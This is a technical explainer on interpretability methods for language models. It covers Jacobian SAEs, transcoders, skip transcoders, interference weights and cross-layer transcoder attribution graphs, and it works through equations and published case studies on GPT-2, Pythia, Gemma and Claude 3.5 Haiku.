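Marks and colleagues got better results in a practical test. They trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that gender predicted the answer perfectly. They inspected the 67 features in the classifier's circuit and removed 55 that seemed irrelevant to the profession. On data balanced by gender, accuracy rose from 62% to 88.5%. This is good evidence that the features matter and that people can interpret them, but it doesn't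 test the links between them.

### Training for sparse links

Links between ordinary SAE features tend to be numerous. In the two-layer case study, 512 features from the first layer had scores more than two standard deviations from the average for a single feature in the second. Jacobian SAEs tackle this during training, by adding a penalty on the links to the reconstruction errors of the two SAEs:

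$$MSE(x, \hat{x}) + MSE(y, \hat{y}) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}|J_{ij}|$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the layer's input and output, $k$ is the number of active features in each SAE, and $J_{ij}$ is the derivative of output feature $i$ with respect to input feature $j$. Farnik and colleagues derived a short formula for these derivatives, which let them train a pair of SAEs on Pythia-70M in 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for a single ordinary SAE. With a moderate penalty, the links between input and output features became much sparser, while reconstruction worsened only slightly, mostly in the output SAE, and the features' description scores hardly changed.

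Sparse links can still be uninformative. One of the strongest links in layer 15 of Pythia-410M connects two features that are both active just before the "'t" in words like "didn't". The link shows that the layer passes this information on, but not what the layer adds to it. Farnik and colleagues consider such pairs subtle to interpret and think the problem needs more work. Their implementation also handles only one layer at a time, and only MLP layers without gates.

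### Why a link may not hold for other inputs

The formula for the Jacobian shows where the dependence on the input comes from:

$$J = E_y\,W_{out}\,\mathrm{diag}\bigl(act'(z)\bigr)\,W_{in}\,D_x$$

$E_y$ holds the encoder rows of the active output features, and $D_x$ holds the decoder columns of the active input features. These rows and columns, like the layer's weights, are fixed after training. The input determines only which features are active and $act'(z)$, the slope of each neuron's activation function at its current sum $z$. For a ReLU, the slope is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. A different input can turn on different neurons and so change the strength or sign of the link between the same two features.

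In Farnik and colleagues' statistics, the derivative for the median pair of features in layer 15 of Pythia-410M had an average size of 0.00068 and a standard deviation across tokens of 0.00026. These estimates are imprecise because the median pair was active together on only six tokens of the sample. Thresholds cause larger failures. They explain most of the roughly 2% of links where the Jacobian failed to predict the effect of lowering an input feature. In these cases, the derivative was near zero, but the output feature was close to switching off.

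Integrated gradients and RelP don't remove this dependence, because integrated gradients describe one path between two inputs and RelP takes its frozen multipliers from one input. A researcher also can't assume that a link will hold wherever the same token appears. Balogh found that a token may need the layer's nonlinearity in one context and not in another.

Averaging a link's strength over many inputs gives a general figure, but Dunefsky and colleagues object that the average doesn't show how much the link matters on any single input. They wanted both kinds of information, so they replaced the layer with a transcoder, whose features are connected by weights that don't depend on the input.

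## Replacing one layer with a transcoder

A transcoder computes the layer's output through its own features, each with its own threshold, so the original neurons drop out of the analysis.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) described an early form of the idea, which was to predict a model's later activations from its earlier ones. The team had tried predicting the neurons' activations from their inputs, and the whole MLP layer's output from the residual stream before it. Both versions produced interpretable features, though the team couldn't yet tell whether they were better or worse than SAE features. The main attraction was much easier circuit analysis, because one can multiply a feature's input weights directly with whatever earlier layers write to the stream, and its output weights with whatever later layers read. Dunefsky and colleagues developed the second version, now called a transcoder,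 into a method for finding circuits.

### Equations and training

A transcoder has the same form as an SAE:

$$z(x) = ReLU(W_{enc}x + b_{enc}), \qquad TC(x) = W_{dec}\,z(x) + b_{dec}$$

Here $x$ is the vector that the MLP layer reads, and $z(x)$ holds the feature activations. Feature $i$ has a reading direction $e_i$, which is a row of $W_{enc}$, and a writing direction $d_i$, which is a column of $W_{dec}$. Training minimises

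$$\lVert MLP(x) - TC(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i(x)$$

An SAE on the layer's output $y$ has the same penalty, but its error term is $\lVert y - SAE(y) \rVert^2$. The SAE takes as input the same vector it reconstructs, so the original layer must run first. A transcoder takes the layer's input instead of $y$, so it can replace the layer, and its encoder describes how to compute a feature from that input.

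Dunefsky and colleagues gave their transcoders 32 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions and trained them on 60 million tokens. In GPT-2 small, this gives 24,576 features in place of 3,072 neurons. Only the transcoder's hidden layer is sparse. Its inputs and outputs are still dense, as Farnik and colleagues point out. A feature's reading direction in GPT-2 small is a list of 768 numbers, which mean little until they are compared with what earlier parts of the model write to the stream.

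### How one feature contributes to another

Suppose an earlier layer and a later layer each have a transcoder. The earlier one adds $\sum_i z_i(x)\,d_i$ and a constant to the residual stream. Feature $j$ in the later layer takes the dot product of the stream with its reading direction $e_j$. The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so the share that comes from feature $i$ is

$$c_{i \to j}(x) = z_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

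The activation $z_i(x)$ depends on the input. The dot product $d_i \cdot e_j$ doesn't, because training has fixed both vectors. It is often called a virtual weight, since the model doesn't store it anywhere as a single number. The formula is the same as gradient times input, but here it is exact, because nothing nonlinear lies on the direct path between the two features. (This assumes that the normalisation before the later layer has a fixed scale, as in other methods.)

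For example, take a two-dimensional stream and a later feature for surnames, with reading direction (1, 1) and a bias of −4. Three earlier features write to the stream. A feature for Polish surnames writes (1, 2), so its virtual weight is 1 + 2 = 3. A feature for English surnames writes (2, −0.5), for a weight of 1.5. A feature for place names writes (−1, −1), for a weight of −2. If nothing else contributes, three inputs might give these results:

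| | Polish surname (weight 3) | English surname (weight 1.5) | Place name (weight −2) | Sum with bias | Activation of later feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 − 4 = 2 | 2 |
| Input 2 | 0 | 4 × 1.5 = 6 | 0 | 6 − 4 = 2 | 2 |
| Input 3 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 0 | 1.5 × −2 = −3 | 3 − 4 = −1 | 0 |

From the first input alone, an analyst would know that the Polish feature can activate the later one. The weights also show that English surnames can activate it and that a place name can prevent it from activating. These are the questions about surnames that Dunefsky and colleagues thought SAEs couldn't answer in general.

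The contribution is added to the later feature's sum before the bias and threshold are applied, so a feature can receive a contribution and still stay off. On the third input, the Polish feature contributes 6 to a feature that stays off. The formula is exact for the transcoders, not for the original layers, so it may not describe the model correctly.

### Paths through attention

A feature can also affect later features at other tokens, through the attention layers in between. An attention head decides how much each token should draw on each earlier token, and then copies information through a fixed matrix, $W_{OV}$. If feature $i$ is active at an earlier token $s$, its contribution to feature $j$ at token $t$ through one head is

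$$z_i(x_s)\; A_{ts}(x)\; \bigl(e_j^{\top} W_{OV}\, d_i\bigr)$$

where $A_{ts}$ is the attention that token $t$ pays to token $s$. The last factor is again a fixed weight. If it is 2, the feature's activation is 3 and the attention is 0.5, the contribution is 3.

Dunefsky and colleagues treat the attention scores as constants, so their method can explain what a head carried from a source token to another token, but not why the head attended to the source token. This leaves out much of the explanation for a behaviour that depends mainly on where the model attends.

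### From features back to tokens

At the bottom of the model, one can connect features to the vocabulary. If the columns of $W_E$ are the model's token embeddings, the *de-embedding* of a reading direction $e$ is

$$W_E^{\top} e$$

This gives each token in the vocabulary a number that estimates how strongly the token would activate the feature. For one feature in the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-ranked tokens were endings of Polish surnames, such as "kowski" and "owicz".

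A de-embedding doesn't depend on a chosen example, unlike the token rankings from a linearised layer. But it covers only the direct path from the token to the feature, so it misses what the first attention layer adds from the context.

Features in higher layers are harder to connect to tokens directly, so researchers trace their connections through lower-layer features. One layer-6 feature in GPT-2 small had two layer-0 features among its strongest fixed connections. De-embedding one gave Polish surnames, and de-embedding the other gave English surnames like "Burnett" and "Hawkins". The layer-6 feature seems to respond to surnames in general. Dunefsky and colleagues could form this hypothesis without reading any text that activated the feature, and they ran their blind studies of features this way.

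### Searching for a circuit

Many earlier features have a fixed connection to any given later feature, but on a given prompt most of them are inactive and contribute nothing. The search for a circuit therefore starts from a prompt.

Dunefsky and colleagues use a greedy search that starts from one feature at one token and computes how much each earlier transcoder feature contributes to it, both directly and through attention heads. The search keeps the largest few contributors and repeats the computation for each, which makes every path one step longer. After each round it discards all but the strongest paths, and it stops when the paths reach a set length. A second procedure merges paths that share features into one graph, which can also include error nodes for the part of each layer's output that its transcoder fails to reproduce.

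The search takes little compute, but it favours a few large contributions over many small ones. Suppose two features contribute 5 and 4 to a target, and twenty others contribute 0.4 each. A graph that keeps only the top two leaves out 8 of the 17 units of input. A researcher should therefore report how much of the target's input the graph accounts for, as well as which features are in it.

### Comparing transcoders with SAEs

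Dunefsky and colleagues compared transcoders with SAEs in GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B by substituting each into the model and measuring the increase in loss at different levels of sparsity. At equal sparsity, the transcoders did at least as well as the SAEs, although one might expect them to need more active features for the same accuracy because they don't receive the output they have to match. Their features were also about as easy for people to interpret. Both used the same learning rate, so some of the transcoders' advantage might disappear if the learning rate were tuned for the SAEs.

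The result didn't carry over to a newer model. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a large release of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, includes one set of transcoders for the 2-billion-parameter version. These raised the loss more than SAEs on the MLP output did. It lists possible explanations, including Gemma's gated layers, a larger benefit from JumpReLU for SAEs than for transcoders, and other training details that favour SAEs. The gated layers are a plausible cause, since a gated neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream and a transcoder feature has only one reading direction. But several things changed at once, so the comparison can't show which one mattered.

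Loss is also an indirect measure of whether a method finds the right features. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests this more directly with a model whose MLP layers have a known sparse structure. Each layer's output is a sum of a fixed number of vectors, one per active neuron, so the learned vectors can be compared with the true ones. A transcoder's final reconstruction error was 3.8 times lower than an SAE's, and its average cosine similarity between each true vector and the closest learned one was 52.6% higher.

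This is good evidence that a transcoder can recover sparse units where they exist. But the test favours transcoders, because the layer already has the form that a transcoder assumes. An ordinary layer has no known correct units to compare the transcoder's features with. Its own neurons are the nearest substitute, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that many transcoder features closely match single neurons.

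### The greater-than case

Dunefsky and colleagues also used transcoders on a behaviour that Hanna and colleagues had explained with neurons in 2023. After "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small tends to predict a number above 37. Hanna and colleagues found that MLP10, the eleventh MLP layer, plays an important part.

The path search on one prompt also gave high credit to features in MLP10, which received information about the first year through an attention head in layer 9. Dunefsky and colleagues then used 100 prompts, one for each two-digit ending of the first year from 00 to 99. For individual MLP10 features, they compared the years that activate the feature, found by de-embedding, with the years it makes more likely, found by direct logit attribution. Together, these describe the feature's role in the year comparison, from input to output.

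To compare features with neurons, they kept only the top few features of the MLP10 transcoder and set the rest to zero. They did the same with the neurons of the original layer. The score for a first year ending in $Y$ was

$$\sum_{y > Y} p(y) \; - \; \sum_{y \le Y} p(y)$$

where $p(y)$ is the probability that the model gives to the ending $y$. If the model put 80% on endings above 37 and 15% on the others, for example, the score would be 0.65.

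The transcoder features scored higher than the same number of neurons when fewer than 24 were used, but their performance dropped sharply at around 24. Dunefsky and colleagues traced the drop to a single feature, number 5315, which works against the correct answer. The model with the transcoder also performed worse on the task than the original model.

The result supports the limited claim that a few transcoder features describe this part of the layer's work more compactly than a few neurons do. The transcoder had an advantage because its top features came from a dictionary eight times as large as the set of neurons. The drop is hard to interpret from this test alone. Feature 5315 might reflect something in MLP10 that opposes the correct answer, as some attention heads do in other circuits, or it might be a product of the transcoder's training. Distinguishing these explanations would require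 intervening on the original layer.

The test also shows why one should plot performance against the number of features instead of reporting a single circuit, because a study that stopped at 20 features would have missed the feature that lowers performance the most.

### Skip transcoders

Whipp's experiments showed that a linear map can predict much of the output of some MLP layers. A plain transcoder has to use some of its features to represent this linear part. Suppose a layer computes $y = x + 2\,ReLU(x - 1)$ from a single number $x$. A transcoder needs one feature for positive $x$, another for negative $x$ and a third for the ReLU term. If a separate linear path carries $x$, the transcoder needs only the third feature, and no features are active when $x$ is below 1.

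Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) added such a path in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*. Their skip transcoder is

$$f(x) = W_2\,TopK(W_1x + b_1) + W_{skip}\,x + b_2$$

Before training, $W_2$ and $W_{skip}$ are zero and $b_2$ is the average MLP output, so the network starts by predicting a constant. Training minimises only the squared error, because TopK already fixes the number of active features.

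SAEs, plain transcoders and skip transcoders were trained on the MLP layers of Pythia-160M, using 8 billion tokens. On average, features from both kinds of transcoder had better description scores than SAE features. The plain transcoders raised the model's loss more than the SAEs did, which again differs from the result in GPT-2 small. The skip connection removed this disadvantage without lowering the description scores.

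The description scores don't cover $W_{skip}$, which has no features to describe. In a model the size of GPT-2 small, it would be a dense matrix of about 590,000 weights. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose left its analysis for later work and didn't trace any circuits. The linear path is easy to include in a circuit, because an earlier feature's effect through it is

$$z_i(x)\,\bigl(e_j^{\top} W_{skip}\, d_i\bigr)$$

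and the second factor is still a fixed weight. The difficulty is deciding what the path means. Where a linear map explains nearly all of a layer's output, the skip path could do most of the work, and well-described features would then account for only a small remainder. It would help to report how much of the output each part supplies.

Researchers have still adopted the design. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) focuses on skip transcoders because they fix the reconstruction problem. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides skip transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

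### Interference weights

If virtual weights are fixed, it might be possible to read the model's general rules from them without running it on any text, rather than explaining only one prompt. The main obstacle is that many virtual weights play no useful part in the model's behaviour. These are called interference weights, and they result from superposition.

The toy network discussed previously stored five features in two dimensions, arranged as a pentagon. Suppose five earlier features write in those directions, five later features read in the same directions, and each earlier feature should activate only its counterpart. The virtual weight between counterparts is 1. But neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so each earlier feature also has a weight of 0.31 to two other later features and −0.81 to the remaining two. Only five of the 25 virtual weights connect counterparts. The network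 can't set the others to zero one by one, because all of them follow from the same few directions, but it can make them harmless with a bias. With a bias of −0.4, a later feature stays inactive at an input of 0.31 and still responds to an input of 1.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) show in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that interference weights can be as large as useful ones, so ignoring every weight below a threshold doesn't always separate the two. They trained a small network to imitate a random sparse set of connections between 128 features, with only 16 dimensions in between, and found that the two kinds of weights overlapped in size. In simpler cases, training a second network from a different random start helped to tell them apart, because only the useful weights tended to agree between the two networks.

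One proposed definition of interference compares each weight with the weight an ideal model would have if it didn't need to compress its features. Another is based on whether removing the weight makes the model's loss worse. The second is easier to apply to a real model, where nobody knows the ideal weights.

### A one-layer language model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) applied the second definition to a model trained on English text and code. The model has one layer, 256 stream dimensions and 1,024 ReLU neurons. It has no normalisation, so every virtual weight is exactly a fixed product of matrices. They fitted a transcoder with 4,096 features to the MLP layer and wrote out every connection between tokens, positions, features and output logits. This expanded 2.9 million parameters into 331 million virtual weights. With the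 transcoder's error added back, the expanded version gives exactly the same outputs as the original.

They measured two properties of each weight. Its *helpfulness* is the average increase in loss when one removes it, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. Its *effectiveness* is an estimate of how much removing it would change the model's predictions, for better or worse. For a weight $w$ to the logit of token $j$, the estimate is

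$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[s^2\,p_j(1 - p_j)\bigr]$$

where $s$ is the activation of the weight's source and $p_j$ is the predicted probability of the token. A large weight can be ineffective if its token is never a plausible continuation when the source is active. With $s = 1$, a weight of 4 to a token with a probability of 0.0001 has an effectiveness of about 0.0008. A weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.2 has an effectiveness of 0.08, which is a hundred times as much.

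The clearest example is on the direct path from the token "IN" to the output, which doesn't involve the transcoder. The largest virtual weight on this path increases the score for "utions". In the training data, "utions" never follows "IN", so the weight can only make predictions worse. It is about a thousandth as effective as the best weights from "IN", because other parts of the model outweigh it. Ranking the weights by effectiveness instead of size moves plausible capital-letter continuations, such as "T" and "E", to the top. Imperfect features can't explain the large weight to "utions", because tokens need no learned dictionary.

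The transcoder features gave mixed results. One feature for Chinese text had its largest weights to pieces of Chinese characters, and those weights were helpful. Another feature responded mainly to word endings in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights were to Arabic-script tokens, and those weights were ineffective and harmful.

A third feature is strongly active only on line breaks in code. It depends on attention to detect that the context is code, while negative weights from other whitespace tokens stop it from activating on them. Its largest positive weights suggest that it responds to a token's position in the text, but the position inputs arrive by two routes that roughly cancel. The weight from the line break itself is small and easy to overlook. Ranking inputs by effectiveness revealed both the line break and the inhibiting tokens.

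### What remains after pruning

Turner and colleagues found that removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights across the whole model raised the loss by about 0.01 nats (the usual unit of loss for language models), compared with a total loss of 3.38. Removing 85% raised the loss by less than 0.1 nats. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the range, so no cut-off separates them cleanly.

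The pruned model is still too large to read. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take 2.43% of the weights, but that is about eight million weights, nearly three times the original model's parameter count. Keeping 99% would take 13.6%. These estimates add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many together could have a different effect. When Turner and colleagues cut the expanded model to about the original number of parameters, it performed much worse.

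The model may still have a simple description. Some of the transcoder's features were polysemantic, and a better set of units might need far fewer connections. For example, rules about languages or parts of speech might replace thousands of separate rules about tokens. But the results are evidence that removing interference from today's features won't be enough.

In a transcoder study, a large virtual weight is therefore a reason to look for a circuit, but it isn't evidence of one. The weight measures what the earlier feature, when active, would add to the later one, not whether the two are ever active together or whether the model's predictions depend on the connection. Averaging actual contributions over a large sample of text is a partial check that takes little compute, since connections that never operate add nothing to the average. Turner and colleagues found that measures of this kind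 agree fairly well with effectiveness, which takes too much compute to calculate for the largest models.

Studying one prompt at a time avoids much of the problem, because an inactive feature contributes nothing however large its weights are. Olah and colleagues give this as their main reason for working on attribution graphs, which trace the active features on a single prompt. Interference between two active features still appears in such a graph, and it should, because it is part of what the model computes on that prompt.

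## Tracing one prompt through a model with every MLP layer replaced

Tracing a prompt from its tokens to the predicted next token requires transcoders for every MLP layer at once. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe a procedure for building an attribution graph with these transcoders. They developed it on 18L, an 18-layer research model, and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. Later studies of open models have adopted the procedure.

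### Cross-layer transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, or CLT. Its features read the residual stream at one layer and can write to the outputs of that MLP layer and all later ones. If $x^{\ell}$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations and the reconstructed MLP output are

$$a^{\ell} = JumpReLU(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{k \to \ell}\,a^{k}$$

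Each feature has one reading direction but a separate writing direction for every layer it can write to. In a 12-layer model, a feature in layer 3 has ten writing directions.

Training fits all the layers together by minimising

$$\sum_{\ell}\lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i}\tanh\bigl(c\,\lVert w_i^{\ell}\rVert\,a_i^{\ell}\bigr)$$

Here $y^{\ell}$ is the original MLP output, $w_i^{\ell}$ joins all the writing directions of feature $i$ into one vector, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants. The tanh function levels off at 1, with tanh(0.5) = 0.46, tanh(2) = 0.96 and tanh(4) = 0.999. An L1 penalty would double as its input rises from 2 to 4, while this one hardly changes. The tanh penalty is therefore closer to a count of active features, and it shrinks strong activations less. The factor $\lVert w_i^{\ell}\rVert$ serves the same purpose as the unit-length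 directions in Bricken and colleagues' SAEs.

The largest CLT for 18L had 10 million features, an L0 of 88 and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, an L0 of 235 and an error of 21.7%. CLTs take a lot of compute to train because of their extra writing directions. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, and that one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,800 hours.

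In return, the CLT gives shorter graphs. Models often strengthen the same information in layer after layer, and per-layer transcoders represent this with a new feature each time. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", they produced a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapsed into features in layer 1. In a pair of graphs for a capital-city analogy, the average path from token to output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it may omit steps that the model takes.

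### The replacement model and its corrected version

The replacement model substitutes the CLT's reconstructions for all the MLP outputs and runs the attention layers as usual. The CLT's features take their input from a residual stream that includes the outputs of earlier features. This input differs from the activations the CLT was trained on, so errors can build up from layer to layer.

With the largest CLT, the replacement model's most likely next token matched 18L's on 50% of test prompts. Barez and colleagues summarise this as about half of prompts from the Pile, a public text dataset, but Ameisen and colleagues had filtered the prompts, keeping only tokens that 18L predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The two models would probably agree more often on the easy tokens this removed, so the figure isn't an estimate of agreement on ordinary text.

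To study one prompt, they build a *local* replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its normalisation scales and the CLT's error at every layer and token. The local model holds the attention patterns and scales at their recorded values and adds each error to the CLT's output. For example, if an MLP layer outputs (1, 4) and the CLT gives (0.8, 3.5), the local model adds (0.2, 0.5).

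| | Replacement model | Local replacement model |
|---|---|---|
| MLP outputs | CLT reconstruction | CLT reconstruction plus recorded error |
| Attention and normalisation | Computed afresh | Fixed at the original values |
| Where it applies | Any prompt | One prompt |
| Agreement with the original | Same top token on about 50% of filtered prompts | Exact |

The exact agreement holds by construction, so it is not evidence that the CLT is good. A CLT whose features were never active would also agree exactly, because the error terms would supply the whole MLP output. The agreement also holds only while nobody changes anything. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and can differ from it elsewhere.

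### Building the graph

Their main example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which 18L completes with "DAG". The attribution graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features at each token, the errors and the likely outputs. An edge measures how much one node directly contributes to another. From a source feature $s$ to a target $t$, it is

$$w_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (d_s^{\,\ell})^{\top}\, J_{\ell}\; e_t$$

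where $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s^{\,\ell}$ its writing direction for layer $\ell$ and $e_t$ the target's reading direction. The matrix $J_{\ell}$ accounts for every route between the two through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Suppose the source has an activation of 2 and writes to two layers before the target reads, and the products for those layers are 0.5 and 0.3. The edge is then 2 × 0.8 = 1.6.

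Freezing leaves the features' own thresholds as the only nonlinearity, so a feature's incoming edges add up exactly to its value before the threshold. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) explain in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that one backward pass from a target gives all its incoming edges, and repeating this for the most influential features gives the graph. Building the graph took them seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion.

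Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total going into its target, so that each node's inputs sum to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, the influence of every node on every other through paths of any length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. On another acronym prompt, the default setting left 55 nodes, while a looser one left 236.

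The last step is to label the features and group those that play the same role on this prompt into "supernodes". For example, three features are active on "Digital" and respond to the word in different cases and contexts. They form one group because only the word's first letter matters on this prompt and all three have positive edges to the same later features. Ameisen and colleagues grouped features by hand because no automatic method they tried covered all the groupings they needed.

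The finished graph has three main paths, starting from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word activate features for outputting its first letter in the right position, which then activate features for outputting "DAG". All these groups of features also contribute directly to the output. Other features represent that the text is in an acronym and that the N is already there.

### Replacement and completeness scores

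Two scores measure how much a graph relies on error nodes. The *replacement score* is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. The *completeness score* is the share of each node's input that comes from non-error nodes, averaged over all nodes and weighted by their influence.

For example, suppose an output receives 6 from a feature and 2 from an error node, and the feature receives 3 from a token and −1 from another error node. The output and the feature each get 75% of their input from non-error nodes, so the completeness score is 0.75. The replacement score is 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56, because the token's influence has to pass through both steps. Neither score is calculated by comparing predictions, so a replacement score of 0.56 doesn't mean that the replacement model gets 56% of tokens right.

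On one prompt that Ameisen and colleagues use to illustrate the scores, the CLT had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, compared with 0.78 and 0.37 for per-layer transcoders. Path length could explain much of the gap in replacement scores. If each step keeps 80% of the influence, about 60% is left after 2.3 steps, and if each keeps 78%, about 40% is left after 3.7. This rough calculation uses path lengths from a different prompt, but it suggests that a CLT can raise its replacement score by shortening paths, whether or not the original model takes the shorter route.

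### Testing the graph with perturbations

The graph describes the local replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues tested its predictions by changing features in the original model. On the acronym prompt, they multiplied the activations of one group of features at a time by −1. Suppressing the features for a word also suppressed those for its first letter, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features for saying "DA". Suppressing the single feature for saying "A" had little effect on the output until they multiplied its activation by −5.

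Some of this agreement is nearly automatic because, with attention fixed, perturbing one feature affects the next through the same directions that determine the edge between them. The knock-on effects are more informative. If a graph shows A activating B and B activating C, suppressing A will almost certainly lower B, but C might not respond as predicted. The tests were also somewhat lenient, since Ameisen and colleagues chose the range of layers for each group that gave the largest effect on the output.

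Haiku's graph for the addition problem "36+59=" gave a more specific prediction. It has one set of paths for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. The same reasoning predicts 92 when the 9 is suppressed, but Haiku answered 91. Both interventions changed only the last digit, which supports the separation between the paths, but the second result doesn't fit this account of how the last digit is computed.

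Ameisen and colleagues also ablated every feature in the graph on 20 prompts and measured how later features changed. The rank correlation between the influence in the graph and the size of the change was 0.72. A feature's influence through all paths predicted its effect on the output better than its direct edge or its activation did.

A stricter test compared the effects of the same change in the local replacement model and in 18L. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the effects. Larger CLTs were slightly worse at predicting the direction of the changes, even though they reconstructed activations better. A graph is therefore more reliable for predicting an intervention's effects a few layers later than at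 the far end of the model.

### What the graph leaves out

Like Dunefsky and colleagues' method, the graph doesn't explain why attention goes where it does. Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show that attention goes to "Sally" because the word before it was also "Aunt". Similarly, when Haiku picks the right date from a multiple-choice list, the graph traces the letter of the answer but not how the model identified the right date.

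This may also be why "National" has so little influence in the acronym graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly on attention, but their perturbation tests can't check this because they also hold attention patterns fixed.

Error nodes contribute to other nodes but have no inputs or labels. They may include concepts missing from the CLT's dictionary. When a request for malware was written in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The graph showed that refusal features were active at the start of Haiku's reply, but not what had activated them.

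Inactive features don't appear, although a feature's absence can matter. Haiku has "can't answer" features, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan, we have to know what kept the "can't answer" features off. Ameisen and colleagues found such features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and including features active on either. This works only if the researcher already has a suitable comparison in mind.

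A graph for one prompt may also include features that are too specific to be active on another. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve.

### Goodfire's replication on GPT-2 small

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, applies the method to the greater-than behaviour, which researchers had already explained in terms of neurons in 2023. Goodfire trained a CLT on GPT-2 small with 589,824 features, an L0 of 79 and a token accuracy of 59%. Goodfire's team built a graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and selected influential features. They then measured which endings each feature promotes for about 100 starting years.

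The graph correctly showed the "11" as the main source of information, and several features promoted later years. One of the most influential features was active in ordinary text just before the larger years in a series. But on the test prompts, it favoured endings above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it can't compare two years by itself. Another feature contributed only for starting years from 06 to 14, and a third only for 11. These look more like special cases in a lookup table than the neurons in the 2023 study do.

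Other features had no obvious counterpart among those neurons. One promoted even endings after odd starting years, and in ordinary text it was also active in phrases like "pros and cons". Another, ranked 14th of 137 by influence, promoted small numbers and so worked against the correct answer. Dunefsky and colleagues found a similar feature in their MLP10 transcoder.

The CLT found relevant features without experiments designed for the task, but it did not find a clean mechanism. Selecting features on a single prompt may be part of the reason, since it favours features specific to the year 1711. Goodfire suggests that combining prompts might give a cleaner circuit. The researchers also chose the clearest features by hand and judged them by their direct effects on the output rather than by interventions.

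### Open transcoders and larger tests

Most researchers now use transcoders that others have released. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, a free library for building graphs, with transcoders for Gemma 2, Llama and Qwen-3 models. In one demonstration, Gemma 2 2B completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph includes features for Texas, although the prompt doesn't mention it. When the team multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set features for California to ten times their values on a similar prompt about Oakland, the probability of "Austin" fell from 0.44 to 0.09, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 0.30. This is good evidence that the model represents the state as an intermediate step, but such large changes reveal little about the strength of the individual edges.

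Hanna and Ameisen tested a knock-on effect more directly. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", Qwen-3 14B activates features for "accountant" before it chooses between "a" and "an". Removing such features made "an" less likely where it was correct. In examples that a model got wrong, multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely. Both effects were far weaker when the researchers froze all the other features, so the "accountant" features must work partly through later ones, as the graph showed. Neither intervention did much where the right answer was "a", the more common article.

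Published figures for how well these stand-ins match their models vary widely, mainly because the studies measure different things:

| Study | Stand-in | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | CLT for 18L | Top token on filtered Pile prompts | 50% match |
| Goodfire | CLT for GPT-2 small | Token accuracy | 59% |
| *CLT-Forge* (2026) | CLTs for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | Graph scores | Replacement about 0.8, completeness about 0.95 |
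| Mao and colleagues | Per-layer transcoders for four Qwen-3 models | Top token on prompts about stored memories | 97.3% to 98.7% match |

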